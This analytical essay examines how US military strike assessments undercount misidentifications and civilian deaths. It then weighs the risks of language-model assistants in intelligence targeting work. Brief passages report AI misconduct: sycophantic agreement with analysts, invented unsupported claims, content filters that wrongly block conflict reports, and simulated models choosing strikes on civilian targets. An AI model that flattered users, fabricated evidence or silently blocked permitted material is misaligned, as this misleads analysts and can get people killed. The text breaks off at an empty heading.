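American forces check their strikes through battle damage assessment, which Cohen describes as having three stages. The first two cover basic questions, such as whether the weapon hit and damaged the intended target. A strike on the wrong house can pass both, because that house was the intended target. In the third stage, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant satellite imagery and other intelligence to judge what happened and how the strike affected the wider mission.

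Establishing who died is harder, because families bury their dead quickly and investigators may be unable to reach enemy-held areas. Staff therefore often go back to the drone video and phone intercepts that led to the strike. A silent phone and a body on the video are good evidence that the missile hit the man with the phone but, as in Takhar, they don't establish who he was.

Sometimes a mistaken strike is discovered only by luck. Khan (2021) recounts in *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* that in April 2016 the US military reported killing Neil Prakash, an Australian recruiter for Islamic State, in a strike on a house in Mosul. Months later he turned up alive, crossing from Syria into Turkey. By the Pentagon's count, the strike had killed four civilians. If Prakash had stayed in hiding, the military might still be counting the strike as a success.

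### How 60% becomes 95%

Suppose a force kills 100 men, believing each to be a fighter, and is right about 60 of them. Investigators or reporters prove that five of the other 40 were civilians, and nobody establishes who the remaining 35 were. If the force records every dead man as an enemy unless somebody proves otherwise, it will report 95 enemies killed and a success rate of 95%.

The first three rows of the table are based on the assumption that one in eight mistakes is proven. In the last row, the force investigates less, and only one mistake becomes known.

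| Fighters among 100 killed | Mistakes | Mistakes somebody proves | Reported success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 5 | 95% |
| 76 | 24 | 3 | 97% |
| 44 | 56 | 7 | 93% |
| 60 | 40 | 1 | 99% |

The reported rate barely changes when identifications become more accurate. Avoiding 16 of the 40 mistakes raises it by two points, while dropping most of the investigations raises it by four. A commander who sees only the last column would judge the fourth row the best, although it has as many mistakes as the first.

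The force could report what it knows instead. If it had good evidence that 30 of the 100 dead were fighters and five were civilians, its true success rate would be somewhere between 30% and 95%. That range is wide, but reporting it would show the commander that nobody had identified the other 65.

### Operation Haymaker

The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes leaked slides from Operation Haymaker, an American campaign against al-Qaeda and the Taliban in north-eastern Afghanistan. The slides cover January 2012 to February 2013 and give a rare view of how a military force recorded the results of its missions. They use "jackpot" for the killing or capture of the specific person a mission targeted, and EKIA, "enemy killed in action", for anyone else killed. The table shows five months of 2012.

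| | Raids | Airstrikes |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| People killed | 2 | 155 |
| People captured | 61 | none listed |
| Jackpots | 13 | 19 |
| Jackpots ÷ missions | 48% | 70% |
| Jackpots ÷ people killed or captured | 21% | 12% |

About 88% of the people killed in the airstrikes were not the intended targets. The slides don't make clear whether the 155 include the jackpots. If they don't, the share is 89%. Over the full 14 months, airstrikes killed 219 people and produced about 35 jackpots, so roughly 84% of the dead were not the intended targets. ProPublica mixes the two counts by assigning the 35 jackpots to the five-month period.

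On the slides, the 70% looks like a success rate. It is the number of jackpots divided by the number of missions, so it would be the same whether the 27 strikes had killed 19 people or 1,900.

The person who leaked the documents, who had worked on such missions in Afghanistan, told The Intercept that the military labelled a dead man "enemy killed in action" (EKIA) unless evidence proved that he was not of military age or not an enemy combatant. US special operations headquarters in Afghanistan declined to comment. This account depends on one anonymous source, but one of the slides is consistent with it. In late October 2012 officers asked for approval to kill Qari Munib, an alleged Taliban subcommander, and rated their confidence between nine and ten out of ten. Within about a week a drone fired at a man whom analysts had matched to signals linked to Munib. The summary slide recorded one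 enemy killed in action, with confirmation that he was Munib still "pending".

Five days after that strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition troops had killed Munib the day before. Either NATO misdescribed the drone strike, or the drone had killed someone else, an unknown man whom the military had already counted as an enemy.

These figures don't show that nearly nine in ten of the dead were civilians. A Taliban commander often travels with other fighters, and the law may permit an attack on them too. ProPublica notes that the others were unidentified, which doesn't necessarily mean they were innocent. If half of the 136 others were fighters, 87 of the 155 dead (56%) were fighters, but nothing in the slides supports that guess over a much higher or lower one.

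The figures don't measure misidentification either. If a strike kills the right commander and five of his guests, the analysts still identified him correctly. Strikes without a recorded jackpot are a better clue. There were 19 jackpots and 27 airstrikes, so at least eight strikes, or 30%, ended without one. In those strikes, the target may have escaped, the analysts may have had the wrong man, or nobody may have been able to confirm who had died.

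Raids scored lower than airstrikes on the slides' own measure, 48% against 70%, but they also produce prisoners, as in the hunt for Saddam Hussein, so a false claim of a jackpot is hard to sustain. Some of the gap could come from weaker checking after airstrikes. Airstrikes could also be more accurate, since a man may escape before soldiers reach his house, whereas a drone can watch him until the missile lands.

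Another leaked slide covers the special operations task force responsible for all of Afghanistan. It lists 14 events that caused civilian casualties in a year with more than 2,000 missions. The source called that figure "highly suspect" and said he knew the real number was much higher.

### The Pentagon's casualty files

The largest public collection of the military's reviews comes from the air war against Islamic State. The New York Times used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 "credibility assessments" of reported civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria between September 2014 and January 2018. In 216 of the assessments obtained, the military judged the report credible, meaning a strike had more likely than not harmed civilians.

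In the military's files, misidentification played a part in only 4% of cases. At the sites the newspaper visited, Khan found it was a major factor in 17% of incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The two samples are not directly comparable, because reporters could study only places they could find and reach, and they included some cases the military had rejected. The gap therefore suggests undercounting but doesn't show how much. Larry Lewis, who studied civilian casualties for the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote with a colleague in 2018 that US reports would probably undercount misidentifications systematically because there were so few troops on the ground.

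Reviewing video probably makes this undercount worse, because video reveals some mistakes much more easily than others. More than half of the credible cases involved somebody who entered the target area after the weapon was on its way. A reviewer can easily recognise that person as a bystander because the video shows him walking in. But if the strike team has labelled a house as a headquarters, a family inside can look like the people who work there.

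In January 2017 the military bombed what it called a "foreign fighter headquarters" in Mosul. The strike hit three family homes, killed 16 civilians and left Islamic State buildings down the street untouched. The video recorded afterwards lasted 82 seconds and showed no civilian dead. In messages to each other, members of the strike team mentioned a wounded man, whom they took for a fighter. The military rejected the report of civilian deaths and accepted it only in September 2020, after years of questions from a newspaper.

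Even a full investigation could fail to correct the original mistake. After a strike at Tokhar, Syria, in July 2016, a task force reported killing 85 fighters at three "staging areas". Its investigation concluded that between 7 and 24 civilians might have been among them. The newspaper's reporters went to the village, collected names house by house and found that the strike had killed more than 120 villagers sheltering there from the fighting.

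The military's own investigators visited the site in only one of the 1,311 cases and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two. Central Command's spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, replied that this may be impossible in hostile territory. That is a fair point about a front line but a weaker one about a city Islamic State had already left. In many cases, the unit that carried out a strike also assessed it. One special operations unit used a single paragraph to dismiss a report of up to nine deaths. An imagery analyst told Khan that superiors who knew they had hit a bad target often had the cameras turned elsewhere.

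Aerial images can expose a mistake if somebody studies enough of them. In November 2016 a task force bombed a supposed explosives factory near Raqqa, partly because of white bags in the yard. Reviewers studied six months of images and decided it was more likely a cotton gin. They also found that the "secondary explosions", which the team had taken as proof of explosives, were reflections from a nearby building. The task force still called the site a legitimate target, but now on the grounds that Islamic State controlled most of Syria's cotton.

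Only about a quarter of the files contain any further review, recommendation or lesson, and the forms have no boxes for the causes of an error. An analyst who wanted to know how often white bags had turned out to be harmless would have had to read thousands of pages. Lewis tried to analyse the assessments together for the 2018 study, but he said almost all of his findings were cut from it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

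If the military can't say how often its identifications are wrong, it also can't show whether new software improves them. In November 2026 Airwars and The Intercept tried to find out from outside the military. According to Shabibi, Maven's object-detection software reached an American base at Baledogle in Somalia in December 2017. The table gives the counts for the two years on either side, as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), and the deaths per strike calculated from them.

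| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum civilian deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths more than tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the extra strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths and the higher rate for the other 19. The rise in the share of harmful strikes is also uncertain, because it compares about nine such strikes with just over 30. A gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in four even if the risk per strike had stayed the same.

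A bigger problem is that the rules for strikes also changed. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened that standard and let lower-ranking officers approve attacks. The military also came to rely more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have raised both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without new software.

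To isolate Maven's effect, researchers would need to compare strikes made with and without it under the same rules, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi accepts that other factors contributed to the rise, and the counts can't rule out that harm would have risen even more without Maven.

Deaths per strike could also make Maven look better than it was. The program was meant to find more targets and speed up attacks. If it succeeded, it led to some of the 89 additional strikes, along with the deaths from those strikes. Dividing deaths by the number of strikes removes that effect.

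Somalia was a poor place to learn from mistakes. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told the journalist Katrina Manson that it was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known wars. In April 2018 US Africa Command announced that a strike had killed five "terrorists" and no civilians. A year later it admitted that a woman and a child were among the dead. Its spokesman called this the command's first confirmed civilian casualty incident in Somalia (The Intercept, 2019). In early 2020 the woman and child were still the only civilian casualties the command had acknowledged from hundreds of strikes and raids over more than a decade (The Intercept, 2020).

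The official total later rose to five deaths. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* puts the likely number at 91 to 167, or 18 to 33 times as many. Airwars relies largely on local reports, which can include errors and propaganda, but it counts only deaths reported by at least two credible sources or confirmed by US forces. The command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, then carried out at least 104 strikes in the first 11 months of 2026, according to DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

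In a report to Congress that became public in August 2026, the Pentagon acknowledged that two strikes in Yemen in 2025 had killed more than 140 civilians. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) calls this one of the largest tolls officially recognised in recent history. Airwars had compiled its own strike-by-strike record of the campaign before the admission.

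### The review that did not follow Minab

After the Minab strike, the military finished the first two stages of battle damage assessment within a week. Three sources told Cohen that the third stage, the full review of the intelligence, almost always comes right after a noteworthy strike. By early July, more than four months later, nobody had ordered it.

The Pentagon had opened an independent investigation to replace the third stage, and a US official said the two could not run together. The investigators had to come from outside Central Command and any agency with a part in the strike. This is a sensible precaution, because the Defense Intelligence Agency may have been responsible for keeping the Minab record current and, if so, would have been reviewing its own mistake. One of Cohen's sources saw no conflict between the two reviews and said the investigators could have used the agency's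 findings as evidence.

The official also said the investigation was taking so long because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. That may well be true, but commanders who were still bombing Iran needed to know sooner which other records were as old as the school's. They could have learned that before anyone decided who was to blame. According to Cohen's sources, Central Command had instead "locked down" what service members told the investigators, and only a handful of officers could see it.

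## Using language-model assistants in analysis

To find every target record as old as the Minab school's, staff would have to read thousands of records and compare them with newer reports and pictures. This is slow work, and intelligence agencies hope language models can take over much of it.

Besides searching, summarising and drafting, language-model assistants can translate and rank reports. Some assistants are agents, meaning they can carry out several steps without a person directing each one. An agent might look up a phone number in one database, find its owner's name in another and add both to a draft.

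### What the agencies use

The CIA's OSIRIS tool summarises publicly available material and answers questions through a chatbot, according to The Cipher Brief's *AI is speeding up intelligence but not the system around it*. In April 2026 the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, said it had run more than 300 AI projects in 2025. In one of them a machine created an entire intelligence product, according to UjasusiBlog's *CIA's First Fully AI-Written Intelligence Report* (2026). Ellis also said the agency would add classified assistants to all its analysts' software over the next few years. They will draft key judgments, edit text, sort large amounts of material and check work against tradecraft standards, the profession's rules for sound analysis, according to Particle.news' *CIA to Embed AI Coworkers in Analyst Tools After First Machine-Written Report*. Because analysts would have these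 assistants in their everyday software, the assistants could affect most of what the agency writes.

SC Media's *CIA reorganizes to embrace AI and quantum computing* (2026) reports that the CIA has since reorganised its technology offices to give AI higher priority. In *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the agency's director, John Ratcliffe, said it had to move fast and could not wait for a risk-free approach.

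NSA deputy director Tim Kosiba said in August 2026 that the agency wants access to every commercial AI model (Defense One, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says*, 2026). In September, the agency's cybersecurity chief said that tasks taking days or weeks would become "much faster" (DiMolfetta, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*, 2026). Kosiba said the aim was to help analysts, not replace them. NSA staff give final approval to ensure that AI systems comply with the law (GovCIO Media, *Defense Intel Agencies Use AI to Counter Advances by Iran, China*). However, approving a system is different from checking each summary it produces.

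There is little public information about language models at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite images and maps.

The US military's contracts are easier to trace. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists those made public up to July 2025. In November 2024 Anthropic's Claude became available on a classified cloud, where its uses included summarising intelligence. Scale AI adapted one of Meta's Llama models for planning and for analysing adversaries. In July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts for agents to help with planning and targeting. Claude later formed part of Maven, although accounts conflict about its role in the Minab strike.

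A contract shows what the military wanted to buy, but analysts may rarely use the tool or may use it for something else. Some work on agents is still research. In the summer of 2026, for example, 27 people from government, industry and universities met at NC State for eight weeks to build agents that help intelligence analysts with very large datasets.

### Forty reports about two men

Suppose an analyst has a file of 40 reports on Karim Daud. Thirty-seven concern a lorry driver in a district where an armed group operates. The other three concern a different Karim Daud, who carries money for one of the group's commanders. Nobody has noticed that the file covers two men. The analyst asks an assistant what Daud does for the group.

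Software has usually split the reports in the file into short passages. The assistant first searches the file for the passages that most closely match the request in wording or meaning, and the language model then writes its answer from those passages. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation.

The search can miss a report. One of the 37 reports puts the lorry driver in hospital on a day when Daud supposedly delivered money. That report spells his name "Kareem Dawood" and doesn't mention the group, so a search for Daud's role could easily miss it. The answer would then omit the best evidence that something is wrong with the file, even if nothing in it about the hospital was false.

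*GeopoliticalQA* (Solopova, Havlytskyi et al., 2026) measured how often search misses relevant passages in a collection of 415 published reports on wars, sanctions and similar subjects. For 93% to 96% of questions, the leading search method found at least one of the passages behind the reference answer, but it found only 78% to 89% of those passages on average, depending on the type of question. Most of these questions needed only one or two passages. If a question about a man's role needs five, and the search has an independent 85% chance of finding each, it will find all five only 44% of the time.

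The assistant then selects which of the retrieved passages to use, and it can treat the two men as one. The passages most relevant to Daud's work for the group are about the money courier. Ten reports chosen at random from the 40 would include at least one of the courier's three about 59% of the time, but ten chosen for relevance will probably include all three. The courier's reports make up only 7.5% of the file, yet they can supply nearly all the evidence against the lorry driver. An analyst can also confuse two men, as the Takhar case showed, but if she reads whole reports, she may notice that one Daud is 25 and the other is 50. A short passage can easily leave out their ages.

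The model can drop caveats when it summarises the passages. Suppose an untested informant reports seeing a man he took to be Daud collecting a bag. The model might shorten this to "Daud collected a bag", which leaves out that the informant was untested and that the identification was uncertain. The risk grows when software summarises summaries. If each round keeps a given caveat 90% of the time, the caveat survives three rounds only 73% of the time.

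### Unsupported sentences

Many assistants cite a source for each sentence so that readers can check it, but the source can be a real report that doesn't support the sentence. For example, the draft may say that Daud met the commander in March and cite a report that says only that both men attended the same large wedding.

Even a low rate of unsupported sentences affects many documents. If 2% of sentences are unsupported, a 50-sentence brief has a 64% chance of containing at least one, because the chance that all 50 are supported is 0.98^50, or 36%.

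| Share of sentences that are unsupported | Chance of at least one in a 10-sentence answer | Chance of at least one in a 50-sentence brief |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 22% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

These figures treat each sentence as independent. If unsupported sentences tend to occur together, fewer briefs will contain any, but those that do will contain more.

If one sentence out of 50 is unsupported, a reviewer who checks ten at random has only a 20% chance of finding it. She would do better to start with the sentences on which the conclusion depends, such as a claim that Daud met a commander. If unsupported, that claim could put him on a target list, whereas an unsupported remark about the weather does little harm.

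### Agreement with the analyst

The wording of an analyst's request can also bias the draft. If she asks for a paragraph explaining why Daud is a courier, she will probably get one, even if the evidence is weak. Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to agree with its user. One likely cause is that developers train models partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to give higher ratings to answers that match their expectations.

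Okumura (2026), in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution*, tested a related problem on four models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.5. In each of six business scenarios, two things occurred together, but the data could not show that one had caused the other. When the prompt asked for an academic assessment, 92% to 100% of the models' answers included a warning about this limitation. When it asked for practical advice, only 7% to 18% did. Of 200 answers to prompts that asked for a specific recommendation or a rationale, only one included the warning.

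A targeting office makes similar requests. Suppose the lorry driver's phone is often near the commander's phone. If an analyst asks a model what she can conclude from this pattern, she may get a careful answer, for example that the two men could live on the same road. If she instead asks for a recommendation because her superior wants one by noon, the same model's answer may leave out the innocent explanation.

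The models could still give the warning. When Okumura asked them to reconsider their answers in terms of causal relationships, they gave it in 71% to 100% of cases. However, caution was the right response in all six scenarios, so the test can't show whether the same reminder would make a model doubt sound evidence needlessly.

An agent can make any of these mistakes look like new evidence. Suppose it saves its summary of the file to Daud's record. A month later, another analyst's assistant retrieves that summary along with the three reports on the money courier, and her draft cites all four documents. The summary contains only what was already in the three reports, but she may count it as corroboration.

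### What good prose can hide

A well-written paragraph from a language model looks like analysis that somebody has already checked, so an analyst may be less likely to question it than a link chart or a suspicion score. With a link chart, she can open the record behind each line. A suspicion score gives her less to inspect, but because it is a number, she may at least ask how often it is wrong.

Suppose the assistant writes, "Daud, a courier for the northern commander, visited the compound in May to collect another payment." The claims in this sentence have very different support. It treats all 40 reports as being about the same man. The word "courier" comes from the namesake's three reports. The visit comes from the lorry driver's phone, which connected to a mast near the compound. The language model added the May payment, which no report mentions. A link chart would at least show the phone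 and the commander as separate dots, and the analyst could ask what connects them.

Prose also hides gaps in the evidence, because a paragraph written from three reports can read as smoothly as one written from 37. A link chart can be missing ties too, but a man with only one recorded tie looks poorly documented on it.

*The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI*, a June 2026 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. It adds that coherent explanations and confident language can create an illusion of understanding, which can spread as analysts share their work.

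Reports written by people have a similar weakness. The Cipher Brief's *After the intelligence cycle* points out that a finished report usually omits the alternatives the analyst considered and the biases she saw in her sources. But her colleagues can ask her how she knows that Daud collected a payment, and she may remember or admit that she guessed. If they ask an assistant, it can generate a plausible reason unrelated to how it produced the sentence.

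Martin's *AI and Expertise*, in the journal's September 2026 issue, describes intelligence as a kind of delegation. Decision-makers cannot watch a missile site or attend a foreign government's meetings, so they delegate their "senses and sense-making" to an intelligence service. An analyst who uses an assistant delegates part of this work again. The commander may then approve a strike on Daud believing that the analyst read the file, when she read only the assistant's one-page summary.

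Time pressure makes this more likely. In *Judgment Under Tempo*, an article in the same issue, Edmondson, a senior analyst at the Office of Naval Intelligence, argues that systems which reward speed and easily readable results can gradually make it harder for analysts to understand a subject more deeply or withhold judgment. Edmondson writes that these pressures rarely cause an immediate error. If so, an office could use assistants for months, produce more briefs than before and see no sign that its analysts were reading fewer of the original reports. Edmondson is arguing from professional experience, and the claim would be worth testing by recording how often analysts open the reports their briefs cite.

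### How well the models do intelligence work

A group that included University of New Hampshire faculty and alumni used the intelligence agencies' rating scale to compare Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot with human analysts. The models did poorly at describing the quality of their sources, expressing uncertainty and distinguishing facts from assumptions and judgments, according to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026). They scored highest on arguing clearly, addressing implications and analyzing alternatives.

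A targeting brief can be well argued even when its source was an untested informant. This is worrying because a reader can easily judge the argument but won't know about the source unless it is stated in the brief.

Solopova and colleagues tested six models on questions about their collection of reports. They gave each model the correct passages to separate writing errors from search errors. Another model, GPT-5.4, graded the answers. The table shows the results for one of the two highest-scoring models, alongside the search results. The last column is an estimate based on the mix of questions in the whole collection.

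| Type of question | Share of needed passages the search found | Answers with a flaw, given the correct passages | Approximate number of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 89% | 28% | 172 |
| Comparison | 88% | 38% | 31 |
| Inference | 82% | 47% | 36 |
| Risk | 78% | 70% | 11 |

Some of the flaws were minor, but about 9% of the answers had a more serious fault, such as a fact or figure that the passages did not support. If the answers averaged five sentences, we would expect roughly that share if 2% of sentences were unsupported.

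The 70% figure for risk questions is very uncertain because it comes from about 11 answers. If seven out of ten answers were flawed, for example, standard methods would give a range of about 35% to 93% for the true rate. The trend of worse performance on questions that required more reasoning is more convincing. Asking whether a man is likely to take part in an attack is much closer to a risk question than to a factual one.

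The six models were small or medium-sized models that anyone can download, and the strongest models of late 2026 would probably do better. But an agency could run a downloadable model on its own closed network, so the results may still be relevant. Solopova and colleagues also found that some commercial services' content filters wrongly blocked reports on conflicts. An assistant that skipped such a report without telling the analyst would leave another gap in her evidence.

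Models may have particular trouble with changes over time, which matter in pattern-of-life analysis. The University of Virginia's *Testing Time* tested 13 models on reasoning about data collected over time. Their judgments often became more convoluted and less reliable when they had more time to reason, and they struggled to express uncertainty or document how they reached their conclusions. An assistant might therefore describe a driver's weekly movements in convincing detail but overlook a sudden change in his route after he sold his phone.

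Drinkall tested a different use, in which models chose military actions for countries in 90 simulated crises. Llama 3.1 chose an average of 3.47 strikes on civilian targets per simulation, compared with 0.90 for Gemini 2.5. These models are now old, and assisting an analyst is a different task from directing a simulated war. But the large difference suggests that an agency should test each model it plans to use, since one model's results may be a poor guide to another's.

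Tests of single skills don't show whether an assistant can produce a sound report from start to finish. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research, uses four criteria for such a report: readers can trace every claim to a source, the stated confidence matches the evidence, the report shows where sources disagree, and an analyst reviews it. No study in the survey demonstrates a language-model system that fully meets all four.

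In Air University's *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, intelligence staff from an Air Force unit describe assistants as exceptionally good at summarising long documents. But they also ask how anyone can verify that the results are objective and traceable to their sources, as the directive on analytic standards requires. The question is reasonable because an office that can't answer it can't know whether 2% or 0.1% of its sentences are unsupported.

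### When the assistant gives wrong advice

The harm from a model's mistakes depends on whether people notice them. The most informative recent experiments on this come from outside intelligence work. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four that used questions on subjects such as physics, probability and logic.

In the first experiment, 123 students answered 30 questions with two options each, then discussed five of them with an assistant. In the first four conversations, the researchers had the assistant always, half the time or never argue for the right answer. After each conversation, students could change their answer before learning whether it was right. Participants in the second experiment were not told whether their answers were right. The table shows how often the assistants persuaded people.

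| | Assistant with a record of right answers | Assistant with a record of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| People learned the right answer after each conversation | 67% | 21% |
| People did not learn the right answer | 38% | 48% |

People who learned the right answers came to distrust a bad assistant, but those who didn't could not tell it from a good one. Jones and colleagues found the two assistants equally persuasive after allowing for chance, so the difference between 38% and 48% doesn't mean they preferred the bad one. People tended to rely heavily on the assistant at first and became more cautious only when they had evidence of its mistakes.

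Analysts who identify targets are usually closer to the group that never learned the right answers. They may even be worse off, because a force that counts the unidentified dead as enemies will make a poor assistant look accurate, and analysts would trust it more than if they had received no feedback.

There are good reasons not to apply the experiment's percentages directly to intelligence work. Jones and colleagues chose hard questions, and students in a trial run got only 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. When people know so little about a question, it is sensible for them to start by following an assistant that sounds knowledgeable. The researchers also told the assistant to argue for wrong answers, whereas an ordinary assistant that treats two men as one does so by mistake. An analyst may know her region well enough to object, but if all she knows about Daud comes from the assistant,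 she has little more to go on than the students did.

Conversation itself seems to increase reliance. In the third experiment, a discussion with an assistant was substantially more persuasive than a bare statement of the answer. In the fourth, assistants persuaded people 83% of the time, compared with 65% for human advisers. Flattery was the tactic most associated with success. An analyst may therefore find it harder to reject an assistant's identification than a label on a map, even if both are based on the same old record.

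Another experiment on the general public, *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), found that people answered 67% of questions correctly when the assistant was right and 25% when it was wrong. Harder questions could explain some of this gap, since the comparison doesn't show how many questions people would have answered correctly without the assistant. People were also less confident and asked more follow-up questions when the assistant was right. The researchers suggest that its correct answers may have been counterintuitive. If analysts behave the same way, they may check an unexpected but true warning that Daud is two people more thoroughly than a false statement that fits their theory.

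There is also evidence that questioning an assistant can help. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), people estimated, before and after talking to a model, how likely its answer was to be right. They moved towards its answer, but less so when it was wrong. In 40 of the cases examined, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the correct answer by questioning it in different ways, or both. But overall, the study found no evidence that people who used the model were more accurate than the model alone. If that were also true of analysts, requiring an analyst to review each answer would give less protection than it appears to.

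*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) uses a design closer to an analyst's work. The researchers put plausible false information into an assistant's answers to imitate invented facts, outdated knowledge and prompt injection (hidden instructions to the model in a document's text). Participants had a time limit but could use the task's source page and a search engine. The researchers measured how much of the false information reached the final submissions. The same method could show whether analysts check Daud's age in the original reports or copy the assistant's mistake.

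*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) describes an experiment in which 32 intelligence analysts made 2,544 judgments about whether pictures were real or made by AI. Training improved their performance. This is encouraging, but the benefit may not extend to written text. A fake picture may contain visible signs that training can teach people to recognise, while a paragraph that merges two men into one can be perfectly written, and the analyst would need to go back to the reports to find the mistake.

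### The case for assistants

Supporters can fairly argue that even an imperfect assistant could greatly reduce omission errors, provided that the analyst reads what it finds. Suppose an analyst without an assistant has time to read ten of the 40 reports and chooses them at random. She has a 75% chance of missing the one that places the lorry driver in hospital, compared with 15% if she uses a search that finds each relevant passage 85% of the time.

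The advantage is greatest when there are too many records for people to read. Suppose a target database has 5,000 records, of which 250 are dangerously out of date. An assistant compares them with newer reports and flags 80% of the outdated records, or 200. It also wrongly flags 10% of the other 4,750, or 475, so fewer than a third of its 675 flags are right. Even so, analysts who spend 20 minutes on each flagged record can find 200 of the 250 dangerous records in 225 hours, while checking the whole database would take 1,667 hours.

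A wrong flag of this kind wastes 20 minutes, but a wrong identification can kill a family, so the same assistant, with the same error rates, is much safer when it raises doubts about a target than when it supplies the reasons for attacking one. About 50 of the other 4,325 records would still be wrong, and staff may treat all of them as checked, as some reportedly did with records that Maven had not flagged.

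Assistants can also look for conflicts within a file. An analyst could ask for every statement about Daud's age, home, job and family, with a link to each original report. The two ages would then appear side by side, even though nobody had suspected a second man. In the Takhar case, an assistant with access to news reports could have searched for a real Zabet Amanullah, but only if someone had asked for that search or designed the assistant to run it automatically.

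Assistants also show promise for writing the case against a target, since the models in the University of New Hampshire comparison scored highly for analysing alternatives. An analyst could tell the assistant to assume that Daud is innocent and explain every report on that basis. This would counter the assistant's tendency to support the theory in her request. However, if the first search missed the hospital report, an assistant working from the same retrieved passages will miss it too, so its failure to find a good objection is weak evidence that there is none.

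Processing more material doesn't always improve people's judgment. *Generative AI for Analysts* (2025), a study of financial analysts, found that their forecasts became less accurate after a data service added AI-generated information. The researchers attribute this at least partly to information overload. Company forecasts differ from targeting in many ways, but an intelligence analyst who receives 40 summaries a day could have the same difficulty, and might be better off with three well-chosen conflicts in the evidence to investigate.

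Some supporters of assistants worry about adopting them too slowly. Schlickenmaier, a former CIA analyst, argues in *Software-Defined Intelligence*, published in *Studies in Intelligence*, that American intelligence agencies risk becoming obsolete if they don't change how they work. Schlickenmaier's main concern is keeping up with what officials need. That is a good reason to adopt assistants for many kinds of work, but it doesn't show that assistants identify people more accurately.

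The Cipher Brief's article argues more specifically that AI tools could record each step of an analyst's work in a searchable log, including steps that a finished report leaves out. If the lorry driver died in a strike, investigators could see from the log that the hospital report had been in the file but the search had not returned it. The log would have to include the actual search, the passages it returned and every version of the draft. An explanation the assistant wrote after the strike would be much less useful, because it could be as fluent and as poorly supported as the original brief.

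## Building checks that catch a wrong identification

Investigators can use a log to trace how an analyst reached a wrong identification, but only after the strike. An office needs checks at the points where errors enter a case to catch the mistake earlier. Researchers have tested some of these checks, mostly on students, online workers and small groups of analysts. No published trial appears to have measured whether a check prevented a mistaken strike, so the evidence for all of them is indirect.

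### A judgment before the tool's answer

An analyst can write down her own view before she sees the tool's output. Suppose she watches a car on video and notes a 20% chance that the driver is a courier. She then opens the software, which labels the car as the courier's, and raises her estimate to 90%. The note shows how much of her confidence came from the label. Without it, she may later believe she had suspected the car all along. The note takes a minute to write, and it gives a later investigator the evidence needed to tell whether she relied too much on the tool or had independently reached the same conclusion.

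In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested whether delaying an AI's suggestion reduces overreliance on it. They asked 199 online participants to choose healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Some saw the AI's suggestion and its explanation immediately, while others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. The delays reduced overreliance but did not eliminate it, and they helped people who enjoy hard thinking more than people who don't. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. An office that chose software based on analysts' preferences could therefore end up with the version that leads to the most overreliance.

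Having analysts answer before they see the tool's output is not enough if they can't return to the evidence. Holbrook's participants had all committed to an answer before the robot gave a different one, and most still reversed theirs.

This check also needs adapting when a program supplies the lead, because nobody has an opinion about a phone before the program picks it out. A supervisor could instead remove the scores and give a second analyst the folder mixed with folders on phones that scored low, though this takes up the analyst's time. If the analyst can't pick out the flagged phone's folder, it probably contains little evidence beyond the score.

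### Explanations and confidence figures

Having software also explain its answer may not help people catch its mistakes. In a 2021 study by Bansal and colleagues, which used product reviews and law school admission questions, explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. People did no better with explanations than without them.

In five experiments with 731 people, mostly on finding routes through mazes, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) found that explanations reduced overreliance when they made the AI's answer much easier to check. A link to last week's picture of the building gives an analyst something to check, whereas "this phone travels like a courier's" does not.

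Displaying the tool's confidence has a similar limit. In a 2020 experiment by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, people predicted strangers' incomes with a model's help. Seeing the model's confidence helped them judge when to trust it, but didn't make their decisions more accurate. The researchers suggested that people also need knowledge the model lacks. An analyst who learns that a label is only 60% likely to be right still needs another source to check it.

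### Dates and origins

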